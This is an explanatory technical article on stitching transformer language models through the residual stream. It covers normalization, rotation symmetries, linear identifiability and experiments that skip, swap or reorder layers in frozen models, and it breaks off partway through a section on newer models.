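# Stitching language models through the residual stream: joining, skipping and reordering transformer layers

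## The residual stream and what it means to join two models

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of one. For each token, the model keeps one vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

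All the layers of a model work on the same vector, so they may store information in it in a common format, and separately trained models may share one too. Two groups of experiments test this. In one, researchers skip, swap or repeat some layers of a single trained model and measure how well it still predicts text. In the other, they run the opening layers of one model, translate the resulting vectors with a simple map, and pass them to the later layers of a second model. A common format would have practical uses. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used such maps to carry interpretability tools from a small model to a larger one.

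### From token to prediction

The models in these experiments are mostly decoder-only transformers, in which each token can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. Much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A table called the embedding gives each token its starting vector h. Every layer then has two parts, or sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and the feed-forward sublayer works on each token's vector separately. Neither overwrites the stream. Each computes an update and adds it:

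h ← h + Attention(norm(h))

h ← h + FeedForward(norm(h))

After the last layer, the model normalizes h once more and multiplies it by the output head, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The final h is the sum of the embedding and all the updates the layers have made, as written out in full in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026).

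The operation "norm" brings the vector to a standard size before a sublayer uses it. Two versions are common. With n for the width of the vector, μ for the mean of its entries and σ for their standard deviation, they are

LayerNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ (hᵢ − μ) / σ + bᵢ

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ hᵢ / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + hₙ²) / n)

The gains gᵢ and offsets bᵢ are learned parameters. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed the second formula on the hypothesis that subtracting the mean contributes little. In the paper's tests, it performed about as well as LayerNorm with less computation. For h = (1, 7), with gains of 1 and offsets of 0, LayerNorm gives (−1, 1), while RMSNorm divides by 5 and gives (0.2, 1.4). Doubling h to (2, 14) changes neither result.

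The length of the stream vector therefore does not affect the update that a sublayer computes. But the model adds the update to the original vector, not the normalized copy, so the same update changes a long vector proportionally less than a short one.

This arrangement is called pre-norm. The first transformers were post-norm. They computed norm(h + f(h)), which rescaled the stream itself after every sublayer. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) describes the pre-norm alternative, including the extra normalization before the prediction, and *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) calls it the current standard. Some models are hybrids. For example, Gemma 2, a Google model often used in stitching work, also normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, computing h + norm(f(norm(h))) (Kim, Lee and colleagues, *Peri-LN*, 2025), so its stream is still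 an unnormalized sum.

Language models are usually scored by cross-entropy loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If a model gives the right token a probability of 1/2 on one occasion and 1/8 on another, the two losses are 0.69 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, here 4. A model that always divided its probability equally among four tokens, including the right one, would have the same perplexity.

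### What a stitch is

Suppose we stop a model A after layer i. A stitch from (A, i) to (B, j) is a map T that turns A's residual stream at that point into a vector that model B can use in place of its own stream after layer j. B skips its first j layers and runs the rest as usual, followed by its final normalization and output head. In the resulting stitched model, A is the front model and B is the back model. The map treats each token separately, and the weights of A and B stay frozen. The tokens have to line up, so the simplest cases are pairs of models that share a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

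In most of this work T is an affine map, T(h) = Ph + b, which multiplies h by a matrix and adds a constant vector. A map from Pythia-70m, whose stream is 512 numbers wide, to Pythia-160m, whose stream is 768 wide, has about 394,000 parameters, compared with 71 million in Pythia-70m itself.

The method comes from image recognition. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, used a map to join two networks after the first convolutional layer and got the same 43% error rate as the unmodified network. Joining networks without a map gave an error above 99%. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, made stitching a general way to compare networks and defined the stitching penalty as the loss of the stitched model minus the loss of the back model on its own.

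Bansal and colleagues also explain why the map should be simple. A powerful enough map could learn the task by itself, so a good result would not be evidence about the front model. To check for this, they used an untrained network with random weights as the front model. The penalty was high, particularly when the join was at a late layer, so their maps were not performing the task alone.

Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 2.36 for Gemma 2 9B and 3.28 when the smaller Gemma 2 2B supplied the first part of the computation. This penalty of 0.92 raises perplexity from about 10.6 to 26.6. A given difference in loss always corresponds to the same ratio of perplexities, so an increase of 0.92 multiplies perplexity by about 2.5 whatever the starting loss.

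One can also score the map without running the back model, by measuring how well T(h) predicts the vector that B would have had at that point. The usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the predictions capture. If the true values are 2, 4 and 6, their squared distances from the mean add up to 8. Predictions of 3, 4 and 5 have squared errors that add up to 2, so R² is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. Predictions of 6, 4 and 2 have squared errors that add up to 32, so R² is 1 − 32/8 = −3. A negative R² means that always guessing the mean would have been more accurate. For whole vectors, the sums run over all dimensions, so a few dimensions with very large variance can dominate the score.

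### Why the vector needs translating

The two models often differ in width, in which case the back model cannot accept the front model's vector. Equal width is not enough, because each model's training determines the coordinate system of its stream. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined two 32-layer models that share a tokenizer and a width of 4,096, and they still had to train a converter.

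A model small enough to calculate by hand shows this. Its stream has two dimensions, and its single layer has one neuron and no attention. The neuron takes a weighted sum of the normalized stream, replaces it with 0 if it is negative, multiplies its output weights by the result, and adds the product to the stream. The vocabulary is "yes" and "no", with output-head rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). A second model is the same except that the embedding, the neuron's input and output weights, and the output-head rows are all rotated 90 degrees clockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (y, −x). Its output-head rows are (0, −1) for "yes" and (1, 0) for "no".

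| Step | Original model | Rotated model | Original's vector put into the rotated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream before the layer | (1, 7) | (7, −1) | (1, 7) |
| After RMSNorm | (0.2, 1.4) | (1.4, −0.2) | (0.2, 1.4) |
| Neuron's input weights | (1, 2) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Neuron's value | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Neuron's output weights | (2, −2) | (−2, −2) | (−2, −2) |
| Stream after the layer | (7, 1) | (1, −7) | (1, 7) |
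| Scores for "yes" and "no" | 1.4 and 0.2 | 1.4 and 0.2 | −1.4 and 0.2 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.17 |

The two models give the same answer to every input, but no vector in one means the same thing in the other. If the vector (1, 7) is passed from one model to the other unchanged, the neuron stays at zero and the prediction flips. Rotating the vector to (7, −1) first restores the original prediction. The vector's length also matters. If the input is (14, −2), which has the right direction but twice the length, the neuron's value is still 3, but the stream ends at (8, −8) and "yes" and "no" tie.

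The same argument works at any width. If Q is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length, we can multiply the embedding and every layer's addition to the stream by Q, then multiply by the inverse of Q wherever a layer or the output head takes the stream as input. RMSNorm scales a vector according to its length, which Q preserves, so RMSNorm(Qh) = Q · RMSNorm(h) and the two multiplications cancel. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove this in *SliceGPT*. The learned gains must first be folded into the neighbouring weight matrices, because stretching single axes does not commute with rotation.

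LayerNorm needs one more step because, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, subtracting the mean singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, which turns a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model with the same outputs.

At a width of 512, a rotation has 130,816 free angles, so every trained model has a very large set of exact equivalents. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) shows that the overall scale of the stream is also free, provided that the embedding and all the updates scale together. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses the same symmetry to rewrite a model at a greater width without changing its function.

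This holds in practice, even with rounding errors. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) randomly rotated a trained model's residual stream and found that the loss barely changed from its baseline of about 3.02. They also found that trained models do have some preferred axes, which they tentatively attribute to the Adam optimizer.

None of this shows that two independently trained models are rotations of each other, but *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) argues that they nearly are. The evidence comes from nine copies of Pythia-70m trained from different random starting points. McCann took a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and applied it to a copy it had not been trained on. In the later layers, the R² of its reconstructions was negative, but it rose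 to between 0.85 and 0.99 after a single fitted rotation.

I would not read too much into the second figure, because in McCann's own controls on a much smaller model, random noise with the right mean and covariance scored 0.94 to 0.98. A high score therefore shows that the vectors lie in the right region, not that each one has the right content. A stricter test on Pythia compared when individual dictionary directions became active in two copies. The average correlation was close to zero before the rotation and only 0.25 to 0.44 after it, so a rotation explains much of the difference between copies, but not all of it.

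The layers of one model share the same coordinates. Layer 5's coordinates can't be rotated alone, because layer 5 adds its output to the same sum as the other layers, and all later layers take that sum as input. Layer 7 can therefore receive the stream as it stood after layer 5, or after layer 9, without any map between coordinates. Elhage and colleagues (2021) also note that multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives a direct connection between the two, however many layers lie in between. A rearranged model may still work badly, because a layer may depend on information that a skipped layer would have supplied.

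### Three claims that a working stitch can blur

When a stitched model predicts text well, concluding that its two halves come from models that work alike conflates three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that layers tolerate each other's outputs, meaning that predictions stay good when a layer receives a vector produced by another layer or model. Loss measures this tolerance, but a layer can tolerate a vector quite unlike the one it normally gets. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) joined small image networks so that the front network stopped at a later layer than the one it replaced in the back network. Accuracy could be high even when the two layers were far apart. They suspect that the stitch had produced a different representation from the expected one, which happened to give similar results.

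A separate claim is that two streams carry linearly related information, so that an affine map predicts one from the other. The evidence for this is R² on held-out text. Even when the match is close, the joined model may not work. *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fitted stitches between large image models and reduced the distance at the join to the order of 0.001. The distance at the final layer was much larger, especially for joins near the input, probably because the frozen layers in between amplified the small remaining error. This happened even though the stitch was a small nonlinear network, which is more flexible than an affine map.

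The strongest claim is that two models compute in the same way, with matching parts doing matching jobs. Neither a low loss nor a high R² can establish this, because both models have learned to predict the same kind of text, so their streams will have a lot in common even if they were computed differently. Testing the claim requires disabling or altering a part of one model and checking whether doing the same to its counterpart in the other has an equal effect. McCann did this with tiny transformers trained to match brackets. Their outputs were almost identical, and a rotation brought R² to about 0.98, but the effects of disabling parts of one model correlated with the effects of disabling their counterparts in another at only 0.52 to 0.69. Each comparison covered just ten parts, and the procedure for pairing them may have missed better pairings, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

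## What theory predicts about a shared format

A rough calculation suggests that swapping two neighbouring layers within a single model should change the residual stream much less than skipping one of them.

### The cost of skipping and of swapping

Let f(h) and g(h) be the updates that two consecutive layers add to the stream h. The three arrangements give

Normal order: h + f(h) + g(h + f(h))

f skipped: h + g(h)

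f and g swapped: h + g(h) + f(h + g(h))

If the updates are small compared with h, then g(h + f(h)) is close to g(h) + J_g f(h). Here J_g is the matrix of derivatives of g, which converts a small change in the layer's input into the resulting change in its output. The normal order then comes to about h + f + g + J_g f, and the swapped order to about h + f + g + J_f g. Subtracting each altered version from the normal one leaves

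Lost by skipping f: f + J_g f

Changed by swapping: J_g f − J_f g

Skipping a layer removes its entire update f, which is a first-order term. Swapping two layers keeps both updates and changes only how each affects the other, which is a second-order term (a derivative multiplied by an update).

Pre-norm keeps the derivatives small because a layer responds only to the stream's direction. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) shows that the derivative of LayerNorm has the standard deviation of the stream's entries in its denominator. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) shows that this derivative is at most the largest gain divided by that standard deviation. Doubling the stream's length therefore halves every layer's derivatives.

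Suppose the stream has norm 100 and each update has norm 5. An update at right angles to the stream turns it by about 5/100, or 0.05 radians. If turning a layer's input by 0.05 radians changes its output by 5%, then J_g f and J_f g each have norm 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. Their difference has norm 0.35 if they are at right angles, and at most 0.5 at any angle. Skipping a layer changes the stream by about 5, which is ten to fourteen times as much.

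*Feed-Forward Steering in Transformer Residual Dynamics* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and State, 2026) proves the same expansion for the two halves of a single layer, attention and feed-forward. It also covers parallel layers, in which both halves take the same input and the error is J_g f alone. Its experiments support the emphasis on direction. Models retained most of their quality when they kept only the part of each feed-forward update perpendicular to the stream. Keeping only the part parallel to the stream was about as harmful as removing the update entirely.

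The assumption about sensitivity is the weak point of the estimate. If turning the input by 0.05 radians changed a layer's output by 100% instead of 5%, swapping could do as much damage as skipping. This can happen when g depends on exactly the information that f supplies, or when a small change moves an attention head from one token to another. Mudarisov and colleagues measured how much each feed-forward sublayer's output changed when its input lacked the preceding attention update. In GPT-2-large, running the attention and feed-forward sublayers in parallel raised the loss by 0.02 when done in the 18 least sensitive layers, and by 0.29 when done in four of the most sensitive. The second-order term is evidently small in some layers and large in others.

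The steps may also be too big for the approximation. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each layer turns the stream. For Pythia-410m, it describes 99.6% of tokens by an idealized path that turns about 0.45 radians at every middle layer, nine times the angle in the example. At that angle, with the same assumption about sensitivity, swapping changes the stream by about 3.2 and skipping changes it by about 5, and the terms the approximation omits are no longer negligible. The first and last layers turn the stream by nearly a right angle, so the approximation does not apply to them. The average turn in the middle layers is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so the approximation should be better in deeper models.

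For a longer stretch of layers, the expansion has one second-order term for each pair of layers, and rearranging the stretch changes the terms for the pairs whose order it reverses. Exchanging two layers that have ten others between them reverses 21 pairs, and reversing a run of ten layers reverses 45. If each reversed pair contributes a change of 0.35 in an unrelated direction, the stream changes by about 1.6 for the exchange and 2.4 for the reversal, whereas skipping ten layers with unrelated updates changes it by about 16. If the pairs' contributions all pointed the same way, they would add up to far more. These figures are distances in the stream, and the effect on the loss also depends on what the later layers do with the difference.

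### Layers as small steps

The calculation treats each layer as a small correction to a vector that is already roughly right. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed this as an account of what residual networks learn. They argue that a group of successive layers refines estimates of the same features, whereas on the older view each layer computes a new and more abstract representation from the previous one. The layers in such a group would need a common format, because each one takes as input the estimates that earlier layers have refined.

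*Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks* (Veit, Wilber and Belongie, 2016) gives a similar account by multiplying out the layers. If three layers were linear, the output would be (1 + f₃)(1 + f₂)(1 + f₁)h, which expands into eight terms, one for each choice of which layers to pass through and which to bypass. A network of n layers has 2ⁿ such paths. Skipping a layer removes the half that pass through it. Swapping two neighbouring layers affects only the quarter that pass through both, which are the terms that were second-order or smaller in the calculation above. Real layers are nonlinear, so their outputs do not split exactly into separate paths.

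Veit and colleagues tested the idea on an image network with 54 residual modules. Deleting almost any single module made no noticeable difference, and the error rose smoothly as they deleted or shuffled more modules. A network without residual connections fell to chance accuracy when they deleted any one layer.

Another version of the idea comes from numerical integration. A differential equation dx/dt = F(x) says how fast x changes at each point, and the simplest way to solve it, Euler's method, is to take repeated steps x + sF(x), where s is the step size. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, point out that a pre-norm layer has this form with s = 1, as does a block of several layers if F stands for the total change the block makes. Running the block twice therefore carries the solution on to time 2, although training fitted the later layers to the state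 at time 1. The paper's remedy is to take K smaller steps that together cover the original interval:

x ← (1 − 1/K) x + (1/K) · block(x)

If x = 10 and a block halves its input by adding F(x) = −x/2, one pass gives 5 and two full passes give 2.5. Two half-steps give 7.5 and then 5.625, which is closer than the single pass to the exact solution of the differential equation dx/dt = F(x) at time 1, about 6.07.

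But training fitted the later layers to 5, the result of the single coarse step, not to 6.07. Any function can be written as x plus a change, so the resemblance to Euler's method does not by itself show that a model approximates a differential equation or that a more exact solution would help. In a toy network from the same paper, the squared error was 0.015 as trained, 2.88 with two full passes and 0.36 with two half-steps. The half-steps avoided most of the added error but still did worse than the unmodified network. The paper's preferred method mixes the result of the small steps with the original single-pass output.

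Liu and colleagues found that updates from neighbouring layers are mostly close to uncorrelated, whereas they would point in similar directions if layers were steps along a smooth path. They instead favour ensemble averaging, in which many layers make separate, noisy estimates of the same overall change and their errors partly cancel. With ℓ independent estimates, the error of the average shrinks as 1/√ℓ. Near its minimum the loss depends on the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should shrink as 1/ℓ.

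To check this, they fitted about 200 data points from the Chinchilla language models and found that this part of the loss falls as depth to the power −1.2 ± 0.3. In small networks trained to imitate a smooth process, the exponent approached −3 once training had converged, while in networks trained to imitate a process with unrelated steps it stayed near −1. The Chinchilla fit is therefore evidence against smooth steps, but it is not conclusive, because the networks imitating a smooth process also had an exponent near −1 before they finished training. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that Liu and colleagues do not explain why the averaging arises, and attributes it to the nonlinearity of attention.

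Refinement and averaging both imply that layers with the same function can be swapped with little harm to the model, but not that all layers have the same function. Liu and colleagues allow that different groups of layers may have different functions, in which case swapping layers within a group should do less harm than swapping them between groups.

### Why neighbouring layers look alike anyway

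The residual stream looks similar at different layers, but this doesn't show that the layers share a common format. Each state contains all the updates that came before it, so the states would look similar even if the layers were unrelated.

Suppose every layer adds an update of length s at right angles to all the others, and ignore the embedding. After l layers the stream has length s√l. The states after layers l and l + k share their first l updates, so their dot product is ls², and the cosine of the angle between them is

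ls² / (s√l · s√(l + k)) = √(l / (l + k))

The predicted cosine is √0.8, or 0.89, for layers 20 and 25, and 0.98 for layers 20 and 21. A cosine of 0.98 between adjacent layers is therefore not evidence that they do similar work.

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, turn this null model into a yardstick for whole networks. They measure similarity by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when the inputs that are similar at one layer are also similar at the other. It runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations and overall scale. Under the null model, the CKA between an earlier layer i and a later layer j is i/j, the square of the cosine. They then combine all the pairs into one number, the effective depth:

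D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k))

Here L is the number of layers, ρ(k) is the average CKA between layers k apart, and the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. D equals L if no two layers are similar and 1 if all are identical. The null model gives D = 2L/(L + 1), which is below 2 at any depth. An effective depth of 1.5 in a 32-layer model therefore does not mean that 30 layers are idle.

D was lower than in the null model for 15 of 16 language models. Llama-3.1-8B scored 1.47 against 1.94 for the null model, or 24% lower, and the other 14 scored 21% to 44% lower. The exception, Gemma-3-12b, scored 17% higher than the null model.

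The controls narrow down the cause:

- Giving the null model each network's actual update sizes and starting vector left all 16 networks below it, so neither explains the gap. When Gahtan and colleagues also gave it the measured similarity between updates, it predicted even lower values than they had observed. The gap therefore comes mainly from updates that resemble each other.
- Extreme values at the first token distort the measurement. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector at that position is up to 310 times as long as normal, and measuring at the second token instead raised the gap from 24% to 41%. Once the researchers scaled all token vectors to the same length, every model fell below the null model, including Gemma-3-12b.
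- Untrained networks with random weights also have a very low effective depth. As a fraction of the number of layers, it differed from the trained value by at most 0.018.

Dividing by the number of layers makes that last difference look smaller than it is. In the 24-layer Qwen3.5-2B, training lowered the effective depth from about 1.5 to 1.08, while the null model gives 1.92. In Llama-3.1-8B, training raised it from about 1.1 to 1.47. The architecture accounts for the low values, but training still visibly changes them.

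The finding that updates resemble each other is compatible with the nearly uncorrelated updates that Liu and colleagues report, because the two measurements differ. Liu and colleagues compared the directions of two updates to the same token. CKA measures whether two sets of updates treat the same texts as similar or dissimilar, and it ignores rotations. If one layer's updates were a rotated copy of another's, the CKA would be 1 even if the two updates to every token were at right angles.

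### What equal predictions imply for two models

None of this applies to separately trained models, which share no updates. The main theoretical result for them is linear identifiability. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves it for a broad class of models that includes GPT-2. Under certain conditions, if two models give the same next-token probabilities for every text, a single invertible matrix converts one model's final states into the other's.

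The proof takes only a few lines. Let u(x) be a model's final state for text x, after the last normalization, and let w(a) be the row of the output head for token a. The probability of a is proportional to exp(u(x) · w(a)), so the ratio of the probabilities of two tokens a and b is exp(u(x) · (w(a) − w(b))). A second model with state u′ and output rows w′ has the same ratios. Taking logarithms gives

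u′(x) · (w′(a) − w′(b)) = u(x) · (w(a) − w(b))

This holds for every pair of tokens. If the states have n dimensions, choose n pairs and put the differences between their output rows into the columns of two square matrices, W for the first model and W′ for the second. Then W′ᵀu′(x) = Wᵀu(x), where ᵀ marks the transpose. If both matrices are invertible,

u′(x) = (W′ᵀ)⁻¹ Wᵀ u(x)

The matrix in front of u(x) is the same for every text.

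For example, suppose two models share three tokens and have two-dimensional states. The first model has output rows (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the second has (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1). If the first model's state is (1, 3), its scores are 0, 1 and 3. The only state that gives the same scores in the second model is (0.5, 2.5). In general, the state (p, q) in the first model corresponds to (p/2, q − p/2) in the second, so the map between them is linear.

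The requirement that W and W′ be invertible is called the diversity condition. It means the output rows must vary in every dimension of the state, which takes at least n + 1 tokens. Language models usually have many more than that. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most 1,600.

The other conditions are more restrictive. The two models must share a vocabulary, because the proof compares the probabilities of the same tokens, and they must have the same width, or W and W′ would differ in size. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops the requirements of equal width and diversity but gets a weaker result, in which the linear relation holds only between the parts of the states that affect the scores. These parts must have the same number of dimensions in both models, so a wide model that used all its dimensions could never match a narrower one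 exactly.

Separately trained models never give exactly equal probabilities, and nearly equal ones may not guarantee that the models' states are linearly related. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove this for closeness measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra cross-entropy loss from predicting one model's tokens with the other's probabilities. They construct two models that always favour the same token but arrange their output rows differently. As the rows get longer, both models become almost certain and the divergence approaches zero, but the states don't change, and no linear map converts one model's states into the other's. In practice, too, some image classifiers that they trained to similar accuracy had quite different representations.

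*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restores the guarantee by using a stricter measure of closeness, the distance between the two models' raw scores before the softmax. If this distance is small enough, the final states must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence also limits the distance, but too weakly to be useful in practice with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The squared distance is at most the divergence times 4(ln τ)²/τ, where τ is the lowest probability that either model gives to any token. With 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least 23 million. Even a divergence of 0.01 would guarantee only that the squared distance is below about 234,000.

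The theorem also does not apply to the middle layers. It depends on the output head turning the final state directly into probabilities, and no such formula links a middle state to the output. Two models of different depth and design could make the same predictions even if their middle states were related in a way that no matrix captures, as long as the later layers undid the difference. Consistent with this limit, Roeder and colleagues found that, across four sizes of GPT-2, final states were more linearly related than states from three earlier layers. If affine stitches work in the middle of the network, the reason must be something the models share in their training or architecture, because equal predictions do not guarantee that such stitches will work.

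## Skipping, swapping and reordering layers in frozen models

In experiments on trained language models, swapping two neighbouring layers does less harm than removing one, as predicted. But models tolerate these changes mostly in their middle layers, and a shared format across layers is only one of several possible reasons.

### Changing one layer at a time

In 2016, Veit and colleagues found that an image network could lose almost any single residual module without noticeable harm. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the test on a transformer. The first layer was crucial, but deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

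In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) altered four GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers and four Pythia models with 24 or 32. At each depth, they either removed one layer or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining. They then compared the altered models with the originals on a million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original accuracy in picking the next token. Changes near either end of the network did the most damage, and in the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than removing one.

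Top-choice accuracy can miss substantial shifts in the probabilities, because it changes only when a different token becomes the most likely. But KL divergence from the intact model, which does measure these shifts, varied with depth in a similar way, as did scores on three benchmarks.

Removing or swapping the first layer ruined every model, whatever its size. The models spread probability over many tokens instead of concentrating it on a single wrong one. Lad and colleagues conclude that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. It converts raw token vectors into the form that later layers use. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the first layer turns the residual stream by nearly a right angle.

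The Pythia and GPT-2 families responded differently to swapping the last two layers. The swap ruined the predictions of some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept theirs. Lad and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but the families differ in several ways that could matter. Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward sublayers of each layer in parallel, while GPT-2 runs them in sequence. GPT-2 also has more layers for its size. GPT-2 XL has 48, twice as many as the similarly sized Pythia 1.4B, so each of its layers can make a smaller change.

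In these two models, Lad and colleagues also measured what a layer adds to the residual stream after a swap. The output of most sublayers pointed in much the same direction as before, so a displaced layer mostly does what it does in its usual place. Attention sublayers in the second half of Pythia depended more on their position.

In the first half of the network, a feed-forward sublayer moved one place earlier produced an output closer to that of the layer it had replaced than to its own usual output. This suggests that neighbouring layers there have overlapping functions, and that what they add depends partly on what is still missing from the residual stream. In the second half, the output of each feed-forward sublayer kept its usual direction, nearly at right angles to its neighbours' outputs.

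Lad and colleagues combine these results with other measurements into a hypothesis of four stages:

- **Detokenization.** The first layers join tokens that belong to the same word or name, and their attention goes mostly to nearby tokens.
- **Feature engineering.** The next layers build up meaning. Probes that test whether a word has the same sense in two sentences are most accurate around the middle of the network.
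- **Prediction ensembling.** From about the midpoint, applying the output head directly to the stream gives predictions that move steadily towards the final ones. Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common.
- **Residual sharpening.** In the last few layers, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens outnumber those that raise it.

The boundaries between stages are approximate, and one layer can take part in several stages. Swapping neighbouring layers is a weak test of whether layers are easier to exchange within a stage than between stages, because few of these swaps cross a boundary.

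### Rearranging the whole middle

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rearranged many layers at once. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24 and lets each token draw on the words both before and after it. They kept the same number of layers in place at each end and changed everything in between, from a single layer to nearly the whole network.

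The Llama tests covered science exam questions (ARC), choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag), working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande), math word problems (GSM8K) and predicting the last word of a passage (LAMBADA). Sun and colleagues rescaled each score so that guessing gives 0 and the intact model gives 1, then took the median. The Llama model stayed frozen, but the usual BERT evaluation includes some fine-tuning, so the BERT results are weaker evidence about frozen layers.

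The table lists the arrangements from least to most harmful. M is the number of middle layers and S is the sum of their normal updates. The middle column gives the total update the stream would receive if no layer's output depended on the others, which is the first-order approximation from the theory.

| Arrangement of the M middle layers | Total update, to first order | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| All take the same input, outputs averaged, three passes | 3S/M | Least |
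| Random order, mean of ten shuffles | S | Slightly more |
| Reverse order | S | More than random order |
| All take the same input, outputs averaged, one pass | S/M | More than reverse order |
| Skipped | 0 | More than one parallel pass |
| All replaced by copies of the centre layer | M times the centre layer's update | Most, soon no better than guessing |

With random or reverse order, the scores fell gradually as the rearranged stretch grew. Reversing the layers swaps the order of every pair, while a random order swaps half of them on average. The earlier estimate was that reversing ten layers changes the stream by about 2.4. By the same estimate, a random order would change it by about 1.7, which agrees with the ranking. Sun and colleagues give a similar explanation, that a random order preserves at least as much of the original sequence as a full reversal.

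The parallel runs are weaker evidence about order than they seem, because averaging the outputs of ten layers gives the stream only a tenth of their combined update. One parallel pass is therefore close to skipping the layers. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of passes grows roughly in proportion to M, which would be expected if the extra passes mainly restored the update to its full size. They explain this by saying that some layers contribute only after others have acted. Adding the updates in full instead of averaging them would help distinguish these explanations.

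Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer removes the same layers as skipping does, except the centre layer. It was much worse than skipping, so the additional harm must come from what the copies add. Ten updates of length 5 move the stream by 50 if they all point in the same direction, but by only about 16 if they are unrelated. Sun and colleagues measured this kind of drift when they replaced a few middle layers of Llama 2 7B. The states moved further apart from one copy to the next, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers. Skipping the same layers left the pattern of similarity between layers close to normal.

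This result rules out the ideas that the middle layers are interchangeable copies of one operation and that the rest of the network can compensate for whatever they add. The layers could still share a format, because a layer can process its input properly and yet harm performance by repeating the same change.

Sun and colleagues also cite the cosine similarity between states at different depths as evidence of a shared format. States in the middle layers are similar to one another, while those at each end form small separate groups. Unrelated updates would also produce some similarity, but in a 32-layer network it would be only about 0.37 between the fourth layer from the bottom and the fourth from the top, where Sun and colleagues report high similarity. The extra similarity could come from a shared format or from a large component that is the same for every text.

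Skipping the same percentage of layers had a similar effect in the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, and Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B. Pythia-6.9B was less robust, particularly to changes in layer order.

### What newer models add

By 2024, researchers were also using this tolerance to make models smaller. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues (2024) pruned deeper layers and lightly retrained the rest. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports that Gromov and colleagues could remove half the layers with little effect on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, but that doing so harmed performance in mathematics.

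Retraining makes this weaker evidence about a shared format, because the remaining layers can adapt to their new inputs. It also doesn't always help. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on ARC after skipping layers, accuracy improved if they skipped fewer than 30% of the layers and fell if they skipped more. They also cite another pruning study, *Shortened LLaMA* (2024), in which the pruned models remained worse at factual questions and long answers even after retraining. Evidently some of the pruned layers held information that the others lacked.

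Csordás and colleagues studied Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, mostly on ten GSM8K problems. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's update changed, relative to its normal size. They recorded the largest change across all tokens and problems so that even a rare dependence would show up.

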